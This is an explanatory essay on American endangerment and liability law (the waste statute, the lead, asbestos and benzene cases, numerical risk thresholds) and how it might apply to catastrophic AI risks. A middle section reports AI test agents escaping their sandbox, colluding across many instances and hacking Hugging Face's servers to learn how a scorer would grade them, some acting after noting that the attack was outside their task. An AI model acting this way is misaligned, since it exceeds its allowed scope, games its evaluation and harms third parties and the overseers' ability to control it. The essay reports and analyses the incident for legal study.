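# Liability and endangerment standards for catastrophic, delayed and irreversible AI risks

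## Legal thresholds of danger and the AI harms that test them

A legal threshold of danger is the point at which a risk becomes serious enough for a regulator, court or prosecutor to act on it. Once a risky activity crosses that threshold, an official can order people to stop, or a judge can make them pay or send them to prison. Legislators and judges set most of these thresholds for familiar dangers, such as fires, poisons, explosives and faulty machines. In the United States, plaintiffs and members of Congress are now trying to apply them to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the harms that people fear from AI have never happened, might take decades to appear and could not be undone.

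Suppose a tank has begun to leak at an industrial chemical store on the edge of a town. Every such store has some chance of poisoning somebody. If any chance justified closing it, the town could have no chemical store, petrol station or hospital laboratory. If officials had to wait for deaths, they would act too late to save the people they are meant to protect. Whoever sets the threshold for closure therefore decides how much unnecessary closure and how much preventable harm to accept. A clear threshold also gives the owner fair notice of what he must do to stay open.

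Some thresholds determine whether an agency can regulate at all. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that greenhouse gases from fossil-fuel power plants endanger public health and welfare. The agency now proposes to rescind that finding, which would end regulation of those emissions and prevent it in future, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration's Revised Attempt* (2026).

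### Acting before harm and acting after it

An inspector can order the owner of a chemical tank to empty it before anyone in the town falls ill. A court can grant the neighbours an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. A legislature can ban the chemical from built-up areas, and in some places a prosecutor can charge the owner merely for exposing people to danger. All of these measures rest on endangerment, a legal state of danger that can justify action before anyone proves an injury. Once people fall ill, they can sue for damages, and the state can punish the owner for the injuries or deaths he caused.

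Liability can also prevent harm, since an owner who expects to pay if a leaking tank poisons a town has a reason to repair it. Most American injury claims require negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. For a few activities, courts impose strict liability, under which defendants pay however careful they were. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) gives the example of blasting with dynamite, where some debris may land in the wrong place whatever the precautions. He would apply the same rule to advanced AI, but concedes that the proposal "doesn't soothe angst about existential risk".

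Damages work only if somebody survives to claim them, can trace the injury to its source, and finds a defendant with enough money to pay. A leak that kills a whole town leaves nobody to make a claim. If a leak instead causes cancers that appear thirty years later, when the owner has long since dissolved his company, the victims have no defendant who can pay. The larger, slower and more irreversible a harm is, the more depends on acting before it happens, when the evidence is weakest.

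In autumn 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would let federal and state attorneys general sue to block developers and operators that commit or attempt hacking offences. Developers would also face civil and criminal liability if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

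### The five variables

Legal tests of danger differ mainly in how they combine five variables. For a corroded tank of solvent, probability is the chance that it bursts. Size is the number of people a burst would hurt, and how badly. Nearness in time can apply to the threat or to the injury, depending on the law. Solvent that has already reached the groundwater is a present threat even if the first illness is twenty years away. Quality of evidence is how reliably the danger is known. An engineer's measurement of the corroded steel is better evidence than a neighbour's report of a smell. Reversibility is whether the harm can be undone, and it distinguishes fumes that sting the eyes for a day from a spill that permanently ruins the town's only well.

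People often confuse a risk's probability with the strength of the evidence about it. A remote risk has a low probability, however severe the harm would be. For example, engineers who have watched thousands of similar tanks may know that one in a thousand bursts each year. An uncertain risk may turn out to be large, but nobody can estimate its probability with confidence, perhaps because the tank is the first of its kind.

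Suppose a large tank has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of bursting and killing 2,000 people. The expected loss is 0.001 × 2,000, or two deaths a year. A small tank with a two-in-three yearly chance of killing three people has the same expected loss. If a court may act only when injury is more likely than not, it can act against the small tank but not the large one. Under a sliding scale, where the required probability falls as the possible harm grows, the court treats them alike. Let *p* be the probability, *L* the loss and *k* the expected loss at which the court will step in. The court acts when *p* × *L* is at least *k*, so the required probability is *k*/*L*. But *k*/*L* approaches zero as the loss grows without limit, so even a poorly supported claim of total ruin would justify an order.

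The probability of harm also depends on the period considered. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 comes to about 5% over fifty years, so an official who considers only the next month and one who considers the tank's working life could draw opposite conclusions from the same engineering report.

### The AI harms at issue

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes a hazard (a potential source of harm) from the event that releases it and from the consequence. For AI, the hazard is usually a capability, which may do good or harm depending on who uses it. Chin defines catastrophic risk as widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order; statutes set different figures.

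In the biological case, the hazard is a model that could help someone make a weapon, and the event is a release by a human attacker. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* describes a near case in which the developer Anthropic said it had blocked a request for help with research that would make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful, while noting that such work can also lead to better vaccines. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, stressed that the many steps of building a pathogen must all happen in the right order and under the right conditions, and that failure is more likely than success.

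People can use AI to carry out cyberattacks without a laboratory, and AI agents can carry them out without human instruction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who picked their three main worries for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks, listed as one option, was the most common choice, though only 26.8% picked it.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It can happen suddenly, or slowly as companies and governments hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. Chin notes that frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) typically assess their models for capabilities related to weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. These assessments don't cover slow loss of control, so regulators have less evidence about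 it.

The entries below are rough judgements, and experts would contest several of them.

| Harm | Remote? | Uncertain? | Delayed? | Irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack with AI help | Probably, since many steps must succeed | Yes | Little, once a release occurs | Yes, for those who die |
| Cyberattack with AI help or by AI agents | No | Only for the largest attacks | Seldom | Often repairable, unless people die or secrets escape |
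| Sudden loss of control | Disputed | Yes | No, once it begins | Yes, if complete |
| Slow loss of control | Disputed | Yes | Yes, perhaps by decades | Probably, at a point nobody can date |

Slow loss of control over AI fits the existing tests worst. Where a statute or court requires imminence, meaning that the threat must be near, an official has to identify an event that is about to happen. When control is lost slowly, there may be no such event until it is too late to act.

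### The breach of Hugging Face

AI has already caused cyber harm, and recent lawsuits and bills rely heavily on one incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing the hacking ability of several models in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. The models had fewer safeguards than its public products. Without any human directing them to, the agents escaped, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained limited private data, and compromised part of OpenAI's own research network.

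METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer would grade their test, and some went ahead even though they had written in their reasoning logs that the attack was outside their task. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and looked mostly at one week in July. They also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, so their findings are better evidence of the attack's scale than of every agent's motive.

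A court may give more weight to the weeks before the attack than to the attack itself, because they bear on what OpenAI could have foreseen. One team at OpenAI had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant that activity was, and the company restarted its tests after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the technical report as a record of several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

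OpenAI and California give conflicting accounts of how OpenAI discovered the incident. OpenAI reports that its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July and that it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face had informed it of the attack.

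In its suit against OpenAI, California wants a judge to order changes in how the company tests its models, and it also seeks penalties and the profits from past conduct. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also quotes current and former employees on the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", a phrase that covers the harm's size, reversibility and nearness. As International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out, these are incidents that the company itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has yet ruled on the claims. OpenAI's spokesman replied, in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the state was singling out one company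 for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

Four nonprofit groups have sued five AI companies and two related entities over the same breach and later incidents. Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), also cites the risk of AI-enabled bioweapons and company leaders' own statements about the danger.

Two US House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the hack. The bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). Another bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated,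 what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Ten House members then urged their leaders to respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur", in a letter quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

All of this depends on inferring the risk of a much larger harm from a small one. The known damage at Hugging Face was modest, and the incident matters mostly as evidence of an underlying weakness. OpenAI itself calls it a "warning shot". The inference is strong for further cyberattacks, because the same kind of failure could recur with more capable agents and more sensitive targets. It is weaker for human extinction, because these agents were trying to raise a test score under reduced safeguards, which is poor evidence that an AI system could take power from people and keep it.

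### How far experts disagree

The best-known figures on that larger risk come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The 1,321 respondents were asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5%, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a median of 10% for a December 2024 survey, with a quarter of answers at 1% or below and a quarter at 25% or above.

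Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize and helped found deep learning, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, though he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised the quality of the evidence, telling Scripps News that scientific claims have to be open to proof or disproof. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the timing. According to Moody's summary of their position, they expect AI to change society over decades, which would leave time to manage its dangers.

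Collecting more estimates settles little. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models the researchers' survey question, but warns that their answers probably echo published expert polls in their training data. A newspaper poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts is more useful to a lawyer because its answers fall into different legal categories. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk of human extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at 60–80%. Other respondents called the risk low, and a third group said nobody knows enough to give a figure. In legal terms, the professors describe a probable harm, the second group a remote risk and the third an uncertain one.

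How much the spread in estimates matters depends on the legal test. If a court requires a catastrophe to be more likely than not, only estimates like those of the three professors would meet the standard. If the court uses a sliding scale, which requires less probability as the possible harm grows, 1% would be more than enough when everyone alive could die, and the gap between 1% and 60% would hardly affect the outcome. The dispute would then be about Khlaaf's point and whether a judge should accept as evidence a probability that nobody knows how to check.

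## Endangerment and imminent hazard in American statutes

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), the federal waste statute, allows the US government and private citizens to sue before pollution has hurt anyone. They must show that waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to health or the environment". Judges have interpreted those words in cases about mercury, chromium and spilled petroleum. They could draw on two disputes from the 1970s, over asbestos-like fibres in Lake Superior and lead in petrol, in which courts had to decide whether a danger counted in law even though nobody could prove it.

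### Asbestos in Lake Superior

From 1955 the Reserve Mining Company crushed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and discharged about 67,000 tons of waste rock a day into Lake Superior. The federal government sued in 1972 over water pollution. In June 1973 the plaintiffs added a claim that the ore contained fibres much like asbestos. Doctors already linked breathing asbestos at work to cancer, but it was much less clear whether people in Duluth would get cancer from swallowing the fibres in their drinking water.

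The trial lasted 139 days, and more than 100 witnesses testified. The judge appointed his own experts, who helped supervise a search for fibres in the air, the water and the tissues of dead Duluth residents. In April 1974 he found that the company's discharges substantially endangered public health and ordered it to stop them immediately, which would have closed the plant. Two days later a federal appeals court suspended his order.

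In *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit kept the injunction but softened it. The court found the potential threat to health serious enough to justify an order, although nobody had shown any harm and the danger was not imminent. It gave the company a reasonable time to start dumping on land or close the plant, but required it to begin reducing its air emissions immediately because the dust in the air seemed a greater threat than the fibres in the water.

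The weak evidence therefore affected how fast the company had to act, but did not excuse it from acting. According to Resources' *Compromise on taconite*, the judges also did not think the danger justified the economic damage of immediately shutting down a plant that produced 12% of American iron ore.

In *Reserve Mining Co. v. Lord* (1976), the Eighth Circuit required the Army Corps of Engineers to supply safe water to Duluth and the other affected communities while Reserve Mining looked for a site on land. The same decision removed the trial judge from the case for bias. Resources' *Another round in the taconite dispute* reports that the court later upheld an order to close the plant by 7 July 1977 unless the company found a suitable site, and imposed $1 million in fines and costs.

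A gradual remedy probably suited this harm. If the fibres caused cancer at all, another month of exposure would add only a little to each person's risk, and clean water could reduce exposure in the meantime. A judge would have much less room to allow extra time if the harm might happen all at once and could not be undone.

### Lead in petrol

In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit reviewed a decision in which an agency, rather than a trial judge, had weighed the evidence. The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Lead is poisonous at high concentrations, and vehicles produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also took in lead from food, and some children swallowed flakes of old paint. Lead has the same effect in the blood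 whatever its source, so the EPA could not isolate the damage done by petrol. It concluded that the emissions posed a "significant risk of harm", especially to city children, and ordered refiners to cut lead in stages over five years.

The manufacturers argued that the EPA needed proof of actual harm, but the court disagreed by five votes to four. The majority pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town and still miss it. Elsewhere in the same act, Congress had required an actual "adverse effect" on health before the EPA could list a pollutant for national air standards, so it must have meant something less by "endanger".

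The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, argued as a fallback that the harm must at least be probable. The majority rejected that too. It in effect adopted a sliding scale, under which either a small risk of a great harm or a large risk of a smaller harm can endanger public health. Its example was the Lake Superior case, where an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" had been enough because the feared harm was cancer. The majority did not say how low the probability could go, and did not need to, because the EPA had found a significant risk from lead.

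The D.C. Circuit also treated danger as partly a question of policy. An agency has to give adequate reasons for its assessment of a risk, but it doesn't have to prove the risk as a fact, and judges ask only whether its conclusion has a rational basis in the evidence. Three of the four dissenters thought the EPA had failed even that test. They disputed one of its theories, that small children swallowed exhaust lead in street dust, because they thought most of the lead settles in busy roads and doubted that toddlers play there. The majority treated this theory only as a supplement to stronger evidence. The dissenters also quoted an internal EPA memorandum conceding that none of the cited studies directly attributed harm to exhaust lead.

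The EPA later made its best-known endangerment finding under a neighbouring section of the act, which covers emissions from new vehicles. The D.C. Circuit had read that section as requiring two steps, so that an emission need only be likely to contribute to air pollution, but the agency must also find that the pollution itself endangers health or welfare. In 2009, under a later wording of the section, the EPA found that greenhouse gases do. It has since rescinded that finding, and it proposes to rescind the separate 2015 finding on power plants. If danger is partly a question of policy, the latitude that let the EPA act early against lead can also help a new administration that wants to stop regulating. It can try to reach a different answer from much the same science, although it too must give the courts adequate reasons.

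### The waste statute, word by word

When Congress passed RCRA in 1976, only the EPA could sue over an endangerment, and only if waste "is presenting" one. Congress changed those words to "may present" in 1980, and in 1984 it gave private citizens a similar right to sue. Under *42 USC 6973*, titled "Imminent hazard", the EPA can sue anyone who has contributed to the handling, storage, treatment, transport or disposal of the waste. It can also issue orders itself, and a court can fine anyone who disobeys them up to $5,000 a day. Citizens usually have to give 90 days' notice, and they cannot sue while the EPA or the state is diligently pursuing its own case.

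The word "may" lowers the probability a plaintiff has to show. The First Circuit's *Maine People's Alliance v. Mallinckrodt, Inc.* (2006) concerned a chemical plant, owned by Mallinckrodt from 1967 to 1982, that had put tons of mercury into the Penobscot River in Maine. Mercury was five times as concentrated in the lower river's sediment as in that of a comparable river. Microbes were turning some of it into methylmercury, a highly toxic form that was building up through the food web. Two environmental groups sued. One of their main experts thought serious harm was "highly likely" but admitted that he had not yet done the research to establish it.

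Mallinckrodt argued that the plaintiffs had to prove that grave harm was more likely than not. It pointed out that the Supreme Court had read "may" as "probably" in an antitrust statute. The First Circuit held that a reasonable prospect of future harm is enough if the threat is near and the harm potentially serious. It compared the expert to someone who has seen a great deal of smoke and wants to look for the fire.

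The word "imminent" limits when the claim can be brought. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western, Inc.* (1996), a restaurant company sued the former owners of its land to recover the $211,000 it had spent three years earlier on removing petroleum-tainted soil. The Supreme Court ruled against the company, partly because the soil no longer endangered anybody. The Court quoted a dictionary that defines "imminent" as threatening to occur immediately, and added that the threat must exist now, "although the impact of the threat may not be felt until later".

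Ten years later, the First Circuit gave an example of such a delay, in which a factory releases a carcinogen today and there is a reasonable prospect that it will cause cancer in twenty years. The threat is already near, even though the illness would be two decades away. It makes sense for a court to act early, because the time to prevent the cancer is before or soon after people take in the chemical, and a court could do little once tumours were about to appear.

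The Tenth Circuit's *Crandall v. City and County of Denver* (2010) reconciles the two decisions, which can look inconsistent because a cancer two decades away does not threaten to occur immediately. It distinguishes the endangerment, which must be imminent, from the harm, which need not be. Buried chemicals, it explains, may take years to seep into a water supply, or a chemical may reach people quickly but take years to make them ill. In both cases the danger already exists, because harm may follow unless somebody intervenes.

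This is a looser meaning of "imminent" than the Eighth Circuit used in 1975, when it said that the daily discharge of possibly carcinogenic fibres was not an imminent danger. Mallinckrodt argued that courts in the 1970s had treated "imminent and substantial endangerment" as a stricter test than "endanger" alone. The First Circuit accepted this as some evidence of what the phrase meant in 1976. But Congress had since added "may", and the laws in the older cases had different wording and purposes.

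"Substantial" means serious, and a plaintiff doesn't have to estimate how many people will be hurt. In *Interfaith Community Organization v. Honeywell International, Inc.* (2005), the trial judge required proof that people were at risk and that the pollution exceeded state limits. The Third Circuit rejected both requirements because the statute protects the environment as well as health, and Congress had not made a federal claim depend on whether a state had set a limit. Pollution above a state limit can still help to prove the case.

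"Endangerment" means potential harm, so nobody has to be ill yet. The plaintiff must still connect the defendant's waste to the danger. The Tenth Circuit described an earlier case in which Oklahoma sought a preliminary order against Tyson Foods over poultry litter spread on fields, but failed because it could not link the litter to the bacteria in the state's rivers.

The trial judge in the mercury case recognized a lower limit and would have refused relief for a risk that was "remote in time, completely speculative in nature, or de minimis in degree". A de minimis risk is one so small that the law disregards it. "Remote in time" must refer to the threat rather than the eventual harm, because otherwise a cancer that takes twenty years to appear would not qualify. None of the three limits is numerical. RCRA differs in this from the regulation of workplace chemicals, where the Supreme Court's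 1980 Benzene decision led to arguments over numerical risk.

The mercury case also shows that a judge can order a company to pay for a study when the evidence is incomplete. Mallinckrodt had to fund an independent study of the river to find out whether the mercury was doing harm and, if so, how to clean it up. The laboratory work alone was likely to cost around $4 million. The company objected that the study might find nothing. The First Circuit upheld the order without requiring proof that the benefits exceeded the costs, though it said it might treat a remedy differently if the cost far exceeded the benefits.

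### A chromium dump and an airport

Honeywell had inherited about 1.5 million tons of waste from a chromium plant in Jersey City. The waste lay 15 to 20 feet deep beside the Hackensack River and contained hexavalent chromium, which causes cancer. On average, the soil held more than 30 times New Jersey's limit for hexavalent chromium. A temporary cover of concrete, asphalt and plastic, meant to last five years, was still in place long after that, and the plastic had more than a million holes per acre. Chromium was still escaping into the river. When an expert put bottom-dwelling animals into sediment from beside the site, between half and all of them died.

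The community group and residents won their suit, and the trial judge ordered Honeywell to dig up the waste. Honeywell wanted to put a new cover over it instead, but the waste swelled unpredictably and cracked whatever lay on top of it. Honeywell's own consultants expected this to continue for at least another 50 years. The Third Circuit upheld the order. It also agreed with an earlier ruling that if a court must err in applying the endangerment test, it should err on the side of protection.

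The Denver claim concerned aircraft deicing fluid, which can produce hydrogen sulphide as it breaks down. The gas smells of rotten eggs and can make people unconscious at high concentrations. Staff at one airport concourse had complained for years, and in September 2005 maintenance logs recorded toxic levels in a basement room. At about that time the airport moved most deicing away from the gates while also sealing cracks in the tarmac, and it later installed fans. Engineers tested the air five times between November 2005 and March 2008 and found no hydrogen sulphide.

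A current and a former employee of United Airlines asked for an order to stop the airport from resuming full deicing at the gates. They lost because the evidence that it would resume was speculative, and nobody had shown that it would be dangerous with the new precautions in place. The Tenth Circuit said it is not enough that someone may later do something harmful with waste, but that it would presumably have allowed an injunction if the airport had been likely to resume a dangerous practice.

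The two cases differ because, if nobody had done anything more, the chromium in Jersey City would have kept leaking, while the air in Denver would have stayed clean. A plaintiff can therefore win on quite uncertain evidence about a process already under way, but lose if the danger depends on a decision the defendant has yet to make.

### Related emergency powers

Pesticide, chemical, consumer-product and workplace laws have their own emergency provisions. The powers below are more closely related to RCRA's and come from a table in the EPA's *Comparison of RCRA § 7003 to Other Enforcement and Response Authorities* (1997).

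| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What the decision can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCRA, section 7003 | Waste that may present an imminent and substantial endangerment | EPA by order, or a court | Stop handling, storage, treatment, transport or disposal, or require other action |
| RCRA, section 3013 | Hazardous waste that may present a substantial hazard | EPA by order | Require monitoring, testing and reports |
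| Superfund law, section 106(a) | Actual or threatened release of a hazardous substance that may present an imminent and substantial endangerment | EPA by order, or a court | Require whatever is necessary to end the danger |
| Clean Water Act, section 504 | Pollution that is presenting an imminent and substantial endangerment | A court, when the EPA sues | Stop the discharge |
| Safe Drinking Water Act, section 1431 | Contaminant in a water supply, or likely to enter it, that may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to health | EPA by order, or a court, if state and local authorities have not acted | Require whatever is necessary to protect health |

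Section 504 of the Clean Water Act still has the "is presenting" wording that Congress dropped from RCRA in 1980. The EPA regards the threshold in section 3013 of RCRA as lower than the one in section 7003. The remedy is also milder, since the owner has to investigate but does not have to stop the activity. For substances already classed as hazardous, another part of the Superfund law lets the agency respond to a substantial threat of release without showing that the danger is imminent, because Congress had in effect decided in advance that those substances were dangerous enough. The agency must still show imminent danger for other pollutants.

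### An AI model under the same wording

An AI model is not solid or hazardous waste, and no American statute applies RCRA's endangerment test to AI. But suppose Congress replaced "waste" with "AI model" and changed nothing else. Suppose also that, in a developer's own tests, its model gave useful help with making a dangerous virus. The developer has just released the model to the public with filters that outside testers sometimes get around. As far as anyone knows, nobody has misused it.

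| Element | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who contributed to its handling or storage | Yes | The developer trained the model and runs it |
| "may present" | Disputed | The tests point to a risk, but nobody has measured how far the model raises the chance of an attack |
| "imminent" | Disputed | The model is available now, but an attacker must still decide to use it |
| "substantial" | Yes | An epidemic could kill many people |
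| "endangerment" | Disputed | Potential harm is enough, but the plaintiff must link it to this model |
| "to health or the environment" | Yes | The feared harm is disease |

On "may present", the plaintiffs would probably compare the developer's tests to the mercury readings in the Penobscot. The comparison is only partly fair. Scientists already knew that methylmercury damages the nervous system, and were mostly unsure how much harm it was doing in that river. Even in the Lake Superior case, where the theory about drinking water was unproven, doctors knew that people who breathed asbestos got cancer. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how often a model's advice leads to a working weapon. The developer would call witnesses to make Eric Xing's point that an attacker must get many laboratory steps right in the right order. The plaintiffs could answer that RCRA's test doesn't require harm to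 be more likely than not, and that on a sliding scale a possible epidemic can meet the test at a lower probability than a polluted river can.

The parties would dispute whether harm is "imminent" when it depends on an attacker. Unlike chromium, which leaks into a river without anyone deciding that it should, a model would start an epidemic only if a person chose to make the virus and succeeded. The developer would rely on the Tenth Circuit's statement about what someone may do in future. The plaintiffs' best reply is that the airport controlled whether the danger returned, whereas a developer that has released a model does not control who misuses it. Their case would be weaker before release, while the model was locked on the developer's servers and no release date was set.

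A claim about loss of control would have different problems. If a developer's agents were already escaping from their test environments, the plaintiffs could point to an existing threat. But a breach that only exposed data would not endanger health or the environment, so they would have to argue that the same weakness could lead to something much worse. If the developer had stopped the tests before trial, it could use the airport's defence, and the outcome would depend on whether it was likely to start them again.

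Delay alone would not defeat a claim over slow loss of control to AI, just as it would not defeat one over buried chemicals that take years to reach the water supply. But the causal link would be harder to show. An engineer can trace the route from a landfill to a well and estimate how long the chemicals will take. A plaintiff who says that companies and governments are gradually giving up decisions to AI would need to show which developer's model is causing this and how it leads to harm. Without that evidence, the claim would probably fail as Oklahoma's did.

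If a judge found an endangerment, the order in the mercury case would be the easiest to copy. The judge could make the developer pay independent experts to study how much the model helps an attacker and whether better filters would work. A study makes sense when the evidence is uncertain, and it costs the developer far less than a shutdown. In Maine, though, the mercury had been in the river for decades, and a few more years made a limited difference. Anyone could keep using a released model while experts studied it, so the judge would also have to decide whether to suspend access before the results were in.

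## How small a risk can be before the law ignores it

American courts have not set a numerical minimum for the risk that counts under the waste statute. Regulators of workplaces, chemical plants and nuclear reactors have often needed one, because they set limits for many sites at once and almost every limit leaves some risk. Most of their figures are for the chance that a given person will die. British and Dutch regulators have also set lower tolerable probabilities for accidents that could kill more people, which is the closest existing model for catastrophic risks from AI.

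### The Benzene case

Benzene, an industrial solvent and a component of petrol, causes leukaemia at high concentrations. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, cut the concentration allowed in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. It did so without finding that anyone had developed leukaemia at 10 parts per million. Its policy was to presume that any amount of a carcinogen is unsafe unless there is clear proof otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage.

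In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit on workplace benzene exposure. The statute allows standards that are reasonably necessary for "safe or healthful employment". Justice Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, so before OSHA issues a permanent standard, it must find that a workplace poses a significant risk of harm and that a change in practices would reduce it. A fifth justice voted against OSHA because he thought Congress had given it too much discretion, and the other four dissented.

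Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, but that a reasonable person might well see a significant risk if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal. Only two other justices joined this part of the opinion. The two figures are a million times apart, and the first is the risk per drink while the second is the risk from regular exposure. Someone who drinks four glasses of water a day for seventy years takes about 100,000 drinks, so a one-in-a-billion risk per drink would become roughly 1 in 10,000 over a lifetime.

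The estimated risk from benzene fell within the gap. An industry witness put deaths from existing exposures at no more than two in 30,000 workers every six years, which is at most 1 in 90,000 a year for each worker, or 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. OSHA might have argued that this risk was significant, but it rejected the estimate and said that nobody could precisely quantify the benefits of a lower limit.

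The three justices also said OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure presented a significant risk. OSHA therefore has to show that the risk is probably as high as, say, one in a thousand, not that a worker will probably fall ill. It can use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists support them. It can also require monitoring and medical tests at exposures below the limit, then tighten the limit if the results are bad.

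Both of Stevens's examples concern one person's chance of death. They don't settle whether a much smaller chance would count if a single accident could kill thousands. The D.C. Circuit's weighing of probability and severity in the lead case suggests that it should.

### One in a million

Even if a statute doesn't mention significance, an agency can sometimes disregard a trivial, or de minimis, risk. In *Alabama Power Co. v. Costle* (1979), an air pollution case, the D.C. Circuit said that agencies may grant exemptions where regulation would achieve little or nothing, unless Congress has written an unusually rigid law. They may not use this power to avoid regulation that does some good but seems too expensive.

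Congress banned food additives that cause cancer in people or animals, and made no exception for small risks. The EPA nevertheless allowed four pesticides in processed food because it considered the cancer risk negligible. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit overruled the agency. Four years later, Congress replaced the ban for pesticide residues with a requirement of reasonable certainty that they will do no harm. If a legislature banned a class of AI models in equally absolute terms, a developer could not escape the ban by proving that its own model was very unlikely to hurt anyone.

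When regulators choose a number, it is often one in a million, but the period varies. Congress used a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer in its 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act to decide when the EPA must consider stricter limits on toxic emissions. By comparison, a risk of one in a million per year adds up to about 1 in 14,000 over seventy years.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive in 2001, divides yearly risks of death into three levels. A risk below one in a million a year is "broadly acceptable". The risk that an activity imposes on a member of the public becomes unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, and for workers the limit is 1 in 1,000. Between those levels, the owner of a site must keep reducing the risk until the next precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth.

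HSE justifies the lower figure by comparing it with the ordinary risk of death. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's chance of dying in a given year is about 1 in 100, so an extra 1 in a million adds little. But HSE still acts on some risks below that level. In the late 1990s, gas accidents killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year, and HSE took action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because their tenants were at greater risk than average.

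Dutch law uses the same number as a maximum. According to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing by Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, a network of Dutch safety specialists, nobody may put a home where an industrial accident would give a person standing outdoors all year more than a one-in-a-million chance of death. Since one regulator treats this level of risk as acceptable background and another treats it as the limit, a developer who cites "one in a million" has not shown that its product would be lawful.

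A limit on each person's risk also works badly for accidents that kill many people at once. Suppose an AI system had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone alive. Each person's risk would just meet HSE's "broadly acceptable" level, although the expected loss would be about 8,000 deaths a year. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of a Dutch engineering textbook, gives the more ordinary example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a death through a technical failure. A thousand such cars would cause one death a century, while ten million would cause 100 deaths a year, even though the risk from each car is the same.

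### When the possible death toll rises

Engineers describe the risk of large accidents with frequency-number curves, or FN curves. These plot *F* against *N*, where *N* is a number of deaths and *F* is the expected number of accidents per year that kill at least that many people. A chemical plant might have an *F* of 1 in 1,000 for ten deaths and 1 in 50,000 for a hundred. The curve cannot rise as *N* grows, because every accident that kills a hundred people also kills at least ten.

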